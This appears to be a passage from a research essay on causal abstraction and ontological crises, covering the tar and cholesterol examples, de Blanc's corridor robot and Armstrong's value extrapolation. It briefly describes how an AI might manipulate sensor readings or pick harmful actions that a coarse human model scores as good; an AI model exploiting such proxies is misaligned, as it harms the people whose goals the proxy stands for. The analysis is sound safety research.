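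Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter *mechanism-level* abstraction, which matches each human-level equation with an arrangement of AI-level equations. The tar chain also passes this test. "Cancer depends on smoking" corresponds to the equation for tar followed by the equation for cancer, and an action on the tar takes place between the two. Some omissions fail the version of the test for probabilistic models. If tar causes both cancer and shortness of breath, the match fails because the equation for tar has to appear twice, once for each effect.

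Methods that learn abstractions from data have the same limitation. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) learn a state map that should still work when the probabilities of the contexts change, by minimising the worst error over a range of such probabilities. For interventions, they average the error over a given list of "relevant" ones, meaning those that make sense or that someone could carry out, and they take ω as given. If the list leaves out interventions on the tar, widening the range of probabilities does not add them.

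The better formulation depends on who will act on the human's model. A doctor who can only advise patients to stop smoking loses nothing by ignoring tar, so the 2019 definition is stricter than necessary in that case. The 2019 test is needed when an AI can change what is in people's lungs. A reasonable compromise would be to apply that test to exactly the interventions the AI can carry out. This requires knowing what the AI can do, described in the terms of the AI's own model.

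### Upward and downward abstractions

Lorenz and Tull explain such differences by the direction in which an abstraction translates queries, which are questions about what happens under a given intervention. In a *downward abstraction*, a map sends each human-level query to an AI-level one. For example, "What happens if we set smoking?" becomes "What happens if we set S?", with the value left open. The human's model of smoking has four such queries, one for each choice of variables to set, and the AI's model has eight. The consistency condition applies only to the four AI-level queries that the map reaches. It doesn't cover the four in which someone sets the tar, because the definition starts from the queries people can ask in their own terms.

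An *upward abstraction* instead uses a partial map ω from AI-level queries to human-level ones. It usually deals with specific settings such as S←1, because many AI-level interventions can carry out the same human-level one. The map must reach every human-level query but can leave some AI-level queries unmapped.

Lorenz and Tull say the downward form better captures the essence of many notions of abstraction, though other authors usually present them in the upward form. They prove that constructive abstraction, in their formulation, is equivalent to a downward abstraction, and they show how to turn it into an upward one by filling in specific values. For the tar model, this gives a map ω defined on the nine interventions that do not set the tar. The other 18 have no counterpart, so ω is undefined at T←1, where the 2019 rule returns ∅.

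This is an improvement for an AI that values its options by action, since a missing value is easier to notice than a wrong one. But the upward form places no condition on the 18 interventions it leaves without a counterpart. Lorenz and Tull show that one can reconstruct any upward abstraction from two downward ones, using an intermediate model with one query for each AI-level query that has a counterpart. The construction doesn't use the unmapped queries, so whether the abstraction holds doesn't depend on whether they are harmless or catastrophic.

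### Treating the action as inaction

If an action has no counterpart in the human's model, a designer could have the AI give it the same value as doing nothing. For the tar, this default gives the same values as the 2019 rule.

This default has some merit. An AI's model may contain thousands of variables that people have never thought about, and most changes to them may be of no interest to anyone. An AI that stopped whenever it was about to move a speck of dust would be useless. The default is right for a case like the yellowed fingers, since washing them changes nothing that the human's model includes.

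Mapping an action to ∅ by default is safe if the action satisfies the consistency condition. It does so if, in every context, its outcome described in human terms is the same as the outcome of doing nothing. For left-over variables, this is the same condition that the 2019 definition of constructive abstraction tests. A designer who relies on the default therefore assumes that the human's model would pass that test.

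When the assumption is false, the AI can both miss helpful actions and choose harmful ones. It assigns no benefit to clearing a smoker's lungs, although doing so would prevent a cancer. For a non-smoker, doing nothing already has the highest possible value, and the AI rates depositing tar as equally good. If a ventilation system that deposits tar is slightly cheaper to run and U gives any weight to cost, the AI will prefer it.

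Combined actions can be worse. If the AI both stops a smoker from smoking and deposits tar, ignoring the tar leaves only "stop the smoking", so the combination receives the full value of 1. Treating the tar as inaction is not a cautious default here, because it hides the harm behind the benefit of stopping the smoking. Under the 2026 formulation, the combination as a whole has no counterpart. A designer would then have to choose between valuing all of it as inaction, which ignores the benefit, and ignoring only the tar, which again gives the combination a value of 1.

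Before each action, the AI could use its own model to check whether the result would differ from that of doing nothing in any way that people would record. But this requires predicting the outcome and applying τ to it. Once the AI has done that, it can compute the value by outcome and doesn't need the default.

### Adding the missing variable

Another remedy is to tell people about the quantity their model leaves out. For the moving object, this means adding the mass M′ to the model alongside the two energies, so that τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh, m). Setting the mass to 10 then has the counterpart M′←10.

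The human's model needs new equations for the energies as well as the added variable. With the old equations, it still predicts 0.5 and 9.81 joules after the mass changes. The new equations could be, for example, K = M′ × (kinetic energy per kilogram) and P = M′ × (potential energy per kilogram), where outside factors supply the amounts per kilogram. The model then correctly predicts 5 and 98.1 joules.

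With this change, the consistency condition holds for every AI-level intervention that has a counterpart, but some actions lose theirs. Setting the speed alone, which was equivalent to doing nothing in the old model, is undefined in the new one because it ties the kinetic energy to the mass without fixing either, and no setting of K, P and M′ expresses that. Setting the height alone also loses its counterpart. As with the tar, this is a gain for an AI that values its options by action.

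The enlarged model is not a strong abstraction, because some human-level interventions no longer correspond to any intervention on the AI's variables. For example, K←5 means giving the object 5 joules of kinetic energy whatever its mass. No single setting of the AI's variables does this for every mass, because a heavy object needs a lower speed than a light one. The AI can still work out the right speed in any particular case.

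For the tar chain, adding the missing variable makes the human's model the same as the AI's, and every error disappears. But the problem returns if the AI's model also includes the DNA damage through which tar causes cancer. Repairing that damage is an action on a left-over variable, so the rule maps it to ∅, just as it did with clearing the tar. The same problem can occur wherever the human's model has a direct link and the AI's model has intermediate steps.

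However, people need only the intermediate steps that the AI can change and that affect something in their model. The 2019 test could help find these, since all four interventions that fail it in the tar example involve the tar. Someone still has to explain each new variable in terms people understand, and measure it if people are to keep track of it. That isn't difficult for tar or mass, but it could be very difficult for a variable that an AI has found useful and nobody has named.

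Merging the missing variable with one that people already have avoids adding a new variable, but it can limit interventions or misrepresent what causes what. Schooltink and Zennaro show this in their larger example, where the missing variable is tar. If tar is merged with smoking or with air pollution, people can no longer intervene on those two causes independently. If it is merged with cancer, cancer appears to cause shortness of breath, and if it is merged with shortness of breath, that appears to cause cancer. They prefer to leave tar out and add a link between the two illnesses to represent a hidden common cause. The human's model can then predict correctly that the illnesses tend to occur together, but an action on the tar still has no counterpart of its own.

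Valuing by outcome needs no new variable in either of the original examples, because the effects that matter appear in the energies and in the cancer. It would need one if the human's model left out an effect as well as a cause. Suppose tar also made people short of breath and the model had no variable for breathing. The AI could then deposit tar, prevent the cancer by some other means, and leave people short of breath. The state map would translate the result as an ordinary non-smoker without cancer, and the value by outcome would be 1.

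## Raising one kind of cholesterol when the human model has only the total

Adding up votes did little harm in the election because every yes vote counts the same. A total is less reliable when its parts have different effects. The standard example is cholesterol, which the blood carries in several forms, chiefly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL).

According to Rubenstein and colleagues, doctors once thought total cholesterol was an important influence on heart disease. Researchers tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total. Some experiments found that a higher total led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. Citing the American Heart Association, Rubenstein and colleagues say the consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both raise the total,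 but they have opposite effects on the heart, so experiments with different diets could get opposite results that were each correct for the diet tested.

Spirtes and Scheines analysed the example in 2004. They called a change in total cholesterol an ambiguous manipulation because different ways of producing it have different effects.

### Why the total fails as an exact transformation

Let L and H be a patient's LDL and HDL in milligrams per decilitre, and let R be a risk score for heart disease. The AI's equations are L = U_L, H = U_H and R = L − H + U_R, where U_R covers everything else that affects the risk. The human's model has only the total T and the risk, so the state map is

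τ(l, h, r) = (l + h, r)

A patient with an LDL of 120, an HDL of 50 and U_R = 0 has a total of 170 and a risk score of 70.

Exact transformation requires a map ω from the allowed interventions on the AI's model onto those on the human's model. For each allowed intervention i, the human-level descriptions of its results must have the same probabilities as the results of ω(i) in the human's model. The map must also preserve order, so if an intervention j does everything i does and more, ω(j) must do everything ω(i) does.

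The requirement that ω preserve order matters for totals. Suppose every patient has an HDL of 50. Setting LDL to 130 fixes the total at 180, and setting HDL to 60 as well fixes it at 190. The AI has only added a step, but in the human's model "make the total 190" replaces "make the total 180". Rubenstein and colleagues use a similar abstract example to show why they want this requirement.

A model with only total cholesterol also fails to match the probabilities. Suppose one treatment holds LDL at 130 and HDL at 50, and another holds them at 120 and 60. Both give every patient a total of 180 and let the risk vary with other factors. The only human-level intervention that does this is T←180, so ω must map both treatments to it. But the human's model makes a single prediction for T←180, and the first treatment leaves each patient with a risk score 20 points higher than the second does. If the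 allowed list contains both treatments, no choice of ω and no equation for the risk can make the transformation exact.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model, the average of several causes can replace the separate causes if one unit of each cause has the same summed effect on the variables downstream. A unit of LDL adds one point of risk here and a unit of HDL removes one, so the result doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, it covers only interventions that set all the causes at once, which excludes setting LDL alone.

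### Setting LDL alone

The rule that derives ω from the state map gives an answer for L←130 that depends on which values HDL can take. With LDL at 130 and HDL free, the total is 130 plus HDL. If HDL can't be negative, the total can be anything from 130 upwards. No human-level intervention allows exactly those totals, so the action has no counterpart. If HDL can be any real number, so can the total, and the rule returns the empty intervention.

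Cholesterol can't be negative, but statisticians often use models that allow it. Jørgensen and colleagues, for example, describe both kinds of cholesterol with bell curves that extend below zero, because this simplifies the algebra. The table shows how this choice affects the counterparts of several actions on the patient above.

| Action of the AI | Counterpart if levels cannot be negative | Counterpart if levels can be any real number | Resulting risk |
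|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | ∅ | ∅ | 70 |
| Set LDL to 130 | undefined | ∅ | 80 |
| Set HDL to 60 | undefined | ∅ | 60 |
| Set LDL to 130 and HDL to 50 | T←180 | T←180 | 80 |
| Set LDL to 120 and HDL to 60 | T←180 | T←180 | 60 |

Under the first convention, an AI that values its options by action would have no value assigned to raising LDL. Under the second, it would treat raising LDL as harmless, because that action and doing nothing have the same counterpart in the human's model. The two conventions differ only about states that no patient can be in.

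Ruling out negative levels doesn't entirely remove the problem. If the levels have no upper limit, setting LDL to zero still lets the total take any value it could take before, so the rule returns ∅ for removing all of a patient's LDL. If the modeller caps HDL at 200 and LDL at 400, the same action has no counterpart. A designer who wants the AI to stop whenever a counterpart is missing would therefore be relying on details such as whether the modeller set upper limits.

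Valuing an action by its outcome avoids these problems. The human's model has a variable for the risk, so the last column follows from the AI's model and τ alone, whatever range HDL has. Several researchers have nonetheless tried to repair the intervention map.

### Soft interventions

A *soft intervention*, such as the nominal counterpart for changing voter 3's vote, replaces a variable's equation instead of setting the variable to a constant. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends abstraction to cover these interventions, provided the new equation adds no causes to those in the old one.

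In one of their examples, a circuit adds two binary inputs. The fine model stores the sum as two binary digits, and the coarse model stores it as one number. Fixing the last digit at 1 makes the sum 3 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. No constant describes this, so under the older rule this intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model. The new definition provides one by replacing the equation for the sum, Y3, with Y3 = 2·Y1·Y2 + 1, where Y1 and Y2 are the inputs.

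Something similar is possible for cholesterol. Suppose both models include the patient's diet, and HDL is 50 on an ordinary diet and 60 on a second one. Setting LDL to 130 then corresponds to "make the total 180 on the ordinary diet and 190 on the second". This counterpart is more useful than the one a changed equation gave voter 3, because people can state it in terms of diets and totals without having heard of HDL.

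It still doesn't give the right risk. Massidda and colleagues prove that the counterpart can change a human-level variable's equation only if the action touches one of that variable's parts. LDL is part of the total, so the counterpart can change the equation for the total but not the one for the risk. On the ordinary diet, setting LDL to 130 and setting HDL to 60 both produce a total of 180. The human's model therefore predicts the same risk for both, although the true scores are 80 and 60. The circuit avoids this problem because nothing in it depends on the sum.

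The cholesterol model does not satisfy their definition, which requires the two sets of equations to agree from every state of the fine model, including states that never arise. Otherwise, one action could have several soft counterparts. The model fails this requirement even when the AI does nothing, because two patients can have the same total but different proportions of LDL. So a soft intervention can describe what the AI did to the total, but evaluating the action still requires knowing which kind of cholesterol changed.

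### Averaging over what "raise the total" could mean

Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition, which lets two fine values share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. They point out that this condition is hard to verify and often false, especially when a machine-learning system has compressed the data. They propose keeping the coarse variable and treating the lost detail as random. A coarse intervention then represents a probability distribution over the fine interventions it could mean, weighted by how often each occurs given the variable's causes.

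The paper's running example has two insurance companies and three plans. The first two plans are cheap and the third is expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under the first plan and 10% under the second. Of the cheap plans that one company sells, 80% are the first plan, so "give this company's customers a cheap plan" leads to approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company sells the cheap plans in the opposite proportions, so the same action with its customers leads to approval with probability 0.26.

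Because the company affects which cheap plan a customer is likely to have, the coarse model needs an extra arrow from company to approval. The cholesterol model would need one from diet to heart disease for the same reason. The human's model could then represent the conflicting experiments correctly, since the effect of a higher total would depend on the diet that produced it. Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that builds such a coarse model from any fine one, and they prove that its results for every coarse question are consistent with the lottery.

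Now suppose that a 10-point rise in total cholesterol has been a rise in LDL in 80% of cases and a rise in HDL in 20%. The first adds 10 to the risk score and the second subtracts 10. The average effect is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = +6

This forecast is sensible if all we know about a patient is that the total went up by 10. It is wrong for an AI deciding whether to give a drug that raises only HDL, because the true effect is −10 and the AI would turn down a helpful treatment.

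The opposite mistake is worse because it makes a harmful action look beneficial. If falls in the total have the same mixture of causes, a 10-point fall lowers the risk by 6 on average. An AI that values its options by this average would count destroying 10 points of HDL as lowering the risk by 6, when it raises the risk by 10. If HDL is easier to lower than LDL, the AI has a reason to lower HDL instead. As with the thermostat, the weights are no guide for an AI that chooses how to produce the change. Once the AI's choice is known, one could put all the weight on HDL, but the result would be the AI's own prediction for that action.

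Setting LDL while leaving HDL to its usual causes still has no counterpart in the human's model, because this definition also covers only interventions on whole groups of variables.

Researchers disagree about where the weights should come from. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, observes that carrying coarse interventions back to fine ones requires a probability for each fine intervention. He reports that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, examined a simpler version of the problem in 2017 and concluded that exact values depend on ad hoc assumptions. Beckers also doubts that a state map exists for many everyday concepts, because speakers have never settled how "civil war" or "being grateful" relates to a microscopic description of the world. If he is right, such concepts are a problem for valuing by outcome too, since it needs the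 state map τ. Total cholesterol is an easy case because its state map just adds up the kinds of cholesterol.

### Which actions count as raising the total

The weights are one assumption behind the figure of +6. Another is that raising LDL counts as an instance of raising the total in the first place. Jørgensen and colleagues list four rules for matching actions to interventions, each of which looks reasonable:

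- An action that has exactly the effects the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on what else is on the modeller's list.
- An action that makes variables depend on each other in ways the model's arrows rule out does not count as an intervention at all.

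They prove that only Sofia's way of matching obeys all four, so anyone who wants testable predictions has to give up one of them.

One option is to give up the first and count as interventions only actions that set a variable independently of its causes. Jørgensen and colleagues show that an experiment can then refute the total-cholesterol model. In their version, LDL and HDL vary independently and equally, and the heart-disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In passive data, the score rises by 0.5 on average per unit of total cholesterol, so the human's model predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. The experimenter then does something that happens to raise LDL by 1. This action counts as an intervention on the total and raises it by 1, but the score rises by 2. The experimenter can see that the prediction failed without knowing that the total has parts.

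Averaging gives the prediction that failed. When the total is one unit higher, LDL and HDL each account for half a unit on average, and 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The human's model is therefore correct by Xia and Bareinboim's standard but incorrect by this one. Given the same facts about the patients, the two standards differ in whether "raise the total" covers every way of raising it or only the usual mixture.

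Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting an action as an intervention only if it is the simplest way to carry out that intervention. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke for a week and some of them take up exercise to compensate. Those people did more than smoke, so their results shouldn't count as the effect of smoking. This matches common sense, but the rule depends on what "simplest" means. In another example, a figure can move to any of three places on the left. The middle one carries a penalty and the other two carry a reward. A model fitted to random movements predicts that going left earns a reward two times in three. That prediction is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random, but if it is to take the fewest steps, the figure always goes to the middle place and is penalised.

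A drug that acts on HDL alone may well not be the simplest way to change a patient's total. If it isn't, then on this reading giving the drug doesn't count as changing the total, and the human's model makes no prediction about it. Limiting the model's predictions this way is reasonable, but it leaves the AI's action without a value. Jørgensen and colleagues see the same difficulty in attempts to make a language model more honest. Developers can use several training methods, and there is no shared convention for whether these count as one intervention.

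### Tying the total to its parts with a constraint

Another approach is to put the total and its parts into one model. An ordinary causal model can't contain both, because it would allow someone to set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180 all at once. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) therefore adds a list of the logically possible states. Its cholesterol model includes a third kind, very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), and requires the total to equal the sum of the three. Including all four variables is useful in practice because LDL is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from the other three.

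In this model, if one sets LDL, HDL and VLDL follow their usual equations and the total changes to match. Setting the total is harder because, if all three parts keep their equations, a new total contradicts them and no state is possible. One first has to *disconnect* at least one part, which means removing its equation so that only the constraint limits it. If one disconnects only LDL, it changes by as much as the total does. If one disconnects all three, any combination with the right sum is a solution, and the ambiguity stays visible, whereas averaging would replace it with one number.

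This reverses the usual difficulty, because the AI's action now has a clear meaning and the human's action is ambiguous. But it helps people only if they accept LDL as a variable in their own model, which again means adding the missing variable.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock also note that one can combine any two models related by abstraction, using the state map as the constraint. If the AI sets LDL to 130 for the patient whose total is 170, the constraint requires a total of 180, but the human's equation for the total still gives 170. No state satisfies both, so under the formalism every claim about the result is vacuously true, including the claim that the patient is cured. Disconnecting the total from its equation brings it to 180. The AI's model gives a risk of 80, so there is still no solution if the human's equation for the risk gives any other number. Once one disconnects that equation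 too, the constraint sets the human-level risk to 80. The calculation then uses neither of the human's equations and is the same as valuing by outcome.

The human then contributes only the state map and the utility function, and the utility function can fail even when the state map is exact. If doctors who trusted the early theory had told the AI to keep total cholesterol low, with U equal to minus the total, both ways of valuing would favour cutting this patient's HDL from 50 to 30 while holding LDL at 120. That would lower the total from 170 to 150 but raise the risk score from 70 to 90.

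## A robot in a corridor that gains a new kind of move

In the cases so far, somebody wrote down the state map, such as counting the yes votes, dropping the tar or adding up the cholesterol. An AI that has learned a new model of the world may have no such map. Its goal refers to the states of a model it no longer uses, so it has to work out which new states correspond to the old ones. This is the ontological crisis mentioned at the start. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to compute the map from the two models.

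De Blanc's motivating example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its classical physics model treats temperature as the movement of atoms. When it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer clearly defined. Defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings would avoid this problem, since the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about changes in the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

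### Four cells become five

A robot believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, but trying to move past either end does nothing. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither end". The goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The robot then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end. One could make a weak case for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be odd.

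The map φ takes each new cell to a probability distribution over the old cells. It serves as the state map τ, except that it can divide a new cell among several old ones. The value of a new cell is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. A second map runs from old cells to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

To choose the two maps, de Blanc compares predictions. Let the matrix T₀ˣ say where the move x leads from each cell in the old model, and T₁ˣ the same for the new model. Let A₀ and A₁ say what the sensor reports in each cell. One can predict a move directly in the new model, or translate the robot's position into the old model, predict the move there and translate the result back. Good maps make the two predictions agree, and the same should hold with the models exchanged. The sensor reports should agree as well. De Blanc's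 method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. When the true result is certain, as it always is in this corridor, D is −log of the probability that the prediction gave to that result. (The paper's printed formula has extra maps in the two sensor terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The version here follows the accompanying text.)

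This is close to the consistency condition, but it adds a mapping back to the first model and requires only the best available fit, not exact agreement. It needs no intervention map because "left" is the same action in both models.

De Blanc fitted the maps by hill climbing, which starts at a random point and makes small improvements until no small change helps. The program found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The ends map to the ends, the second new cell to the second old cell, and the fourth new cell to the third old cell. The middle new cell maps to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. Neither is a proper match, because each is one step from an end, while the middle cell is two steps from both ends. The resulting utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as intuition suggests.

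De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point, which is true of the ends but not of the middle cell. The middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of 0.276. This does no harm here because all the cells involved have a value of 0. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the new middle cell would have had a value of 0.496.

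### A move that the old model lacks

De Blanc treats the robot's possible moves and sensor readings as fixed by its body and the same in both models, and leaves replacing sensors or motors to future work. The paper therefore contains no example of a new move, but one is easy to add. Suppose the robot discovers a third move, "down". In the right-end cell, "down" takes it through a hatch into a cellar, a sixth cell. Everywhere else, "down" does nothing. From the cellar, "left" leads up a ramp to the fourth cell and "right" leads up another ramp to the fifth.

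The sum that de Blanc minimises should now have eight terms, two for each of the three moves and two for the sensor. Nobody can compute the two terms for "down", because the old model has no matrix for where "down" leads.

One could fill the gap by treating the unmapped action as inaction, the default, so that "down" leaves the robot where it is in the old model. The old right end then has to match both the cell the robot leaves and the cellar it arrives in. If the ends still map to the ends, φ⁻¹ has to place the old right end partly in the cellar, or one of the new terms is infinite. The other new term is smallest when φ maps the cellar to the old right end. This gives the cellar a value of 1, so under the assumption that "down" does nothing, the resulting map shows no loss of value from going down.

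The alternative is to leave the two terms out. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that we keep the published fit for the five corridor cells and that φ⁻¹ sends no old cell to the cellar. We then only have to choose which old cells φ assigns to the cellar. This choice depends on only three facts about the cellar: where "left" leads, where "right" leads and what the sensor reports.

Suppose the sensor reports "neither end" in the cellar, and let φ give weight c to the third old cell and d to the old right end. The old model gives probability 0.715d to arriving in the fourth cell after "left", since φ⁻¹ places the third old cell there with probability 0.715. It gives probability c + d to arriving in the fifth cell after "right", and probability c to the sensor report. Putting weight on the other two old cells does not increase the product of these three probabilities, so c + d = 1. The product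 is then 0.715cd, which is largest when c and d are both a half. The cellar is then worth 0.5.

The table repeats the calculation for other cellars. The misfit is the sum of the three divergences, using natural logarithms.

| Sensor report in the cellar | Where "left" and "right" lead | Best match among the old cells | Value by outcome | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | Fourth and fifth cells | Right end | 1 | 0.3 |
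| Neither end | Fourth and fifth cells | Half third cell, half right end | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Left end | Fourth and fifth cells | One third left end, two thirds right end | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| Neither end | Both to the middle cell | Half second cell, half third cell | 0 | 4.0 |

These values have little to do with whether anyone would want the robot in the cellar. Much of the cellar's value depends on the sensor reading, which de Blanc rejected as a basis for goals. A different sensor report changes the value from 1 to 0.5, and a report of "left end" makes the cellar worth more than a report of "neither end", although the goal is to be at the right. The values would be the same whether the cellar were a charging station or a room where somebody is asleep on the floor, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states.

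The size of the misfit is not a reliable warning. By the same measure, the ordinary middle cell has a misfit of 2.1, which is larger than the cellar's in the first two rows. An alarm with a threshold high enough to ignore the middle cell would therefore also miss the cellar in those two rows.

If the cellar has no way out, "left" and "right" leave the robot where it is. The misfit is then infinite for every φ, because the old model, translated back, gives no probability to staying in the cellar. The misfit becomes finite only if φ⁻¹ gives some old cells a chance of being the cellar. If it gives all four the same very small chance, the two moves fit equally badly whichever old cells φ maps the cellar to, so the sensor report almost alone determines that mapping. If the report is "right end", the robot counts as having fully achieved its goal, even though it is permanently trapped in the cellar.

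### What valuing by outcome gets right and what it leaves out

Valuing by outcome is still a reasonable method in general. It gave a usable number for the changed vote, the heavier load, the cleared tar and the drug that raises HDL, where valuing by action gave either no number or a wrong one. It also avoids the question of which intervention an action is. People often judge by outcome too, as when a patient who has no idea how a drug works says whether it helped.

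There is also a simple argument for valuing actions by outcome. If the AI's model predicts the outcome correctly, the state map describes it correctly, and U covers everything people care about, this method gives the right value for every action, with or without a counterpart. On this view, a missing counterpart is harmless in itself, and any error in the value comes from the prediction, the state map or the utility function.

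The trouble is that a new action puts pressure on the map and the utility function. As with the thermostat, states that share a human-level description get the same value, so cost or convenience decides between them. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist's table of outcomes records whether the pear is gone and whether resources were wasted. It has no entry for the moth eating native plants instead, a possibility the conservationist has not considered. An AI might foresee that the moth will eat first the cactus and then the native plants. Translated into the conservationist's terms, this is "pear eradicated", the best result in the table. (The example draws on Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did eradicate the cactus. Other imported pest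 controls there ended badly.)

Some new states also have no good human-level description. They still receive a value, because τ covers every state and de Blanc's φ distributes every new cell among the old ones. Under τ, a new state gets the value of some old state, and under φ it gets an average of old values. Its value therefore always lies between those of the worst and best states that people rated.

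Valuing by outcome gives every new cell in the corridor a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the cellar is really worth −1,000, and a route to the right end carries a 1% risk of ending there. The route's expected value is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, but valuing by outcome puts it at 0.99 or more, whichever old cells φ assigns to the cellar. A better fit cannot correct this, because the −1,000 has to come from the utility function. A designer could have the AI be cautious or ask a person when it meets an unfamiliar state, but the AI would first have to recognise the state as unfamiliar.

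### Extending values when concepts break down

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has worked on extending the utility function itself. Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when the concepts behind a goal stop working in a new model. *Concept extrapolation* extends a concept to the new model, and *value extrapolation* does this for the concepts on which values depend. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold.

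Armstrong's main example is a set of pictures in which the smiling faces have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". An AI that gets its reward for "happy" pictures doesn't need to distinguish the face from the writing. Once it can change the writing, a picture can say "happy" without showing a smile, and the AI should produce several candidates for what the reward meant, one based on faces and another based on text. The new data determine which features the AI needs to distinguish. A picture of a zero above another zero contains hundreds of curves that could each be used to classify it, but if the AI then sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it mainly needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom digit.

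"The right end" splinters in the same way when the robot finds the cellar. In the old corridor it meant the last cell on the right, the place where the sensor reports "right end", and the place where moving right changes nothing. If the sensor also reports "right end" in the cellar, the cellar fits only the second description. The candidate goal based on the sensor report then values the cellar at 1, and the other two value it at 0. Armstrong's method has the advantage of keeping this disagreement visible, whereas De Blanc's reduces it to a single number.

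Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that there are always too many candidates. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer every day. "I want a high bank balance" and "I want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that" therefore fit all the evidence so far equally well. Armstrong generally handles disagreement with a conservative mixture that partly satisfies each candidate, but that fails here because the two candidates are exact opposites once the blockchain is long enough. Armstrong accepts that such mixtures don't work for directly opposed values and calls them a placeholder.

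Armstrong also dismisses the second candidate because it is more complicated, because other human preferences don't suddenly reverse, and because people asked about such a reversal would say they don't want it. These are good reasons to ignore the length of a blockchain, but they are less helpful for a feature that might matter, and Armstrong relies on human judgement to tell the two kinds of feature apart. An action with no counterpart in the human's model may well change something that people have never had reason to judge.

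Armstrong told AXRP that choosing among the candidates is a smaller problem than having the right one on the list at all, and that asking a human to choose is a stopgap for present systems. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that good candidates are fairly easy to find. For example, if an AI with a good model of the world learns from videos of happy people, "make videos like these" fits the data best, but "make people happy" should be not far behind. In the corridor, all three candidates concern the robot's position and its sensor readings. None involves a person asleep in the cellar, because no corridor cell ever had anybody in it.

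In the comments on Armstrong's post *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, one reader asked how anyone would know that value extrapolation had been solved. Armstrong compared this to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the moon. NASA could have pointed to a series of solved subproblems and a tested plan. He said the equivalent for value extrapolation would include success in every case that people can test completely, theoretical models of extreme cases, failed attempts to break the method, and inspection of the AI's internal workings. The commenter replied that most of these were standard aims, and that the theoretical part was new but looked about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel.

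Another commenter doubted that people are good at extending their own values. The commenter argued that the evidence comes from people who live among others much like them and benefit from cooperating, so we can infer little from it about an AI that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. Armstrong answered that he put little weight on the human record, except as something to investigate. A third commenter thought value extrapolation was the same as *coherent extrapolated volition*, an older proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong replied that the older proposal extrapolates the person, while value extrapolation extends concepts from one model to another and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology.

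That last difference is a drawback here. Concepts can be extended from the AI's side alone, but the old concepts don't include any concern the conservationist may have for native plants. That concern would emerge only if someone told the conservationist about the moth.

### Newly discovered acts and outcomes in decision theory

Economists and philosophers study what happens to a person's beliefs and preferences in that situation, which they call *awareness growth*. The person's list of possibilities gets longer, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities already on the list. The best-known theory is in Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism*, a 2010 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2013.

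In this framework, a state of the world specifies what each available act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states, for a total of 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, according to what the new act would do, for a total of 2³ = 8. A robot that learns of "down" and the cellar at the same time discovers both a new act and a new consequence, so a model that had two of each would grow to 3³ = 27 states.

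Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery does not change the person's preferences among the old prospects. They prove that the ratios between the probabilities of the old states then stay the same. For example, if two old states had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the first remains twice as likely as the second after the person discovers a new consequence. The theory allows the new states to take up a tenth of the total probability, which lowers the two to 0.36 and 0.18, or nine tenths, which lowers them to 0.04 and 0.02. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ruling the new states out again by ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original probabilities.

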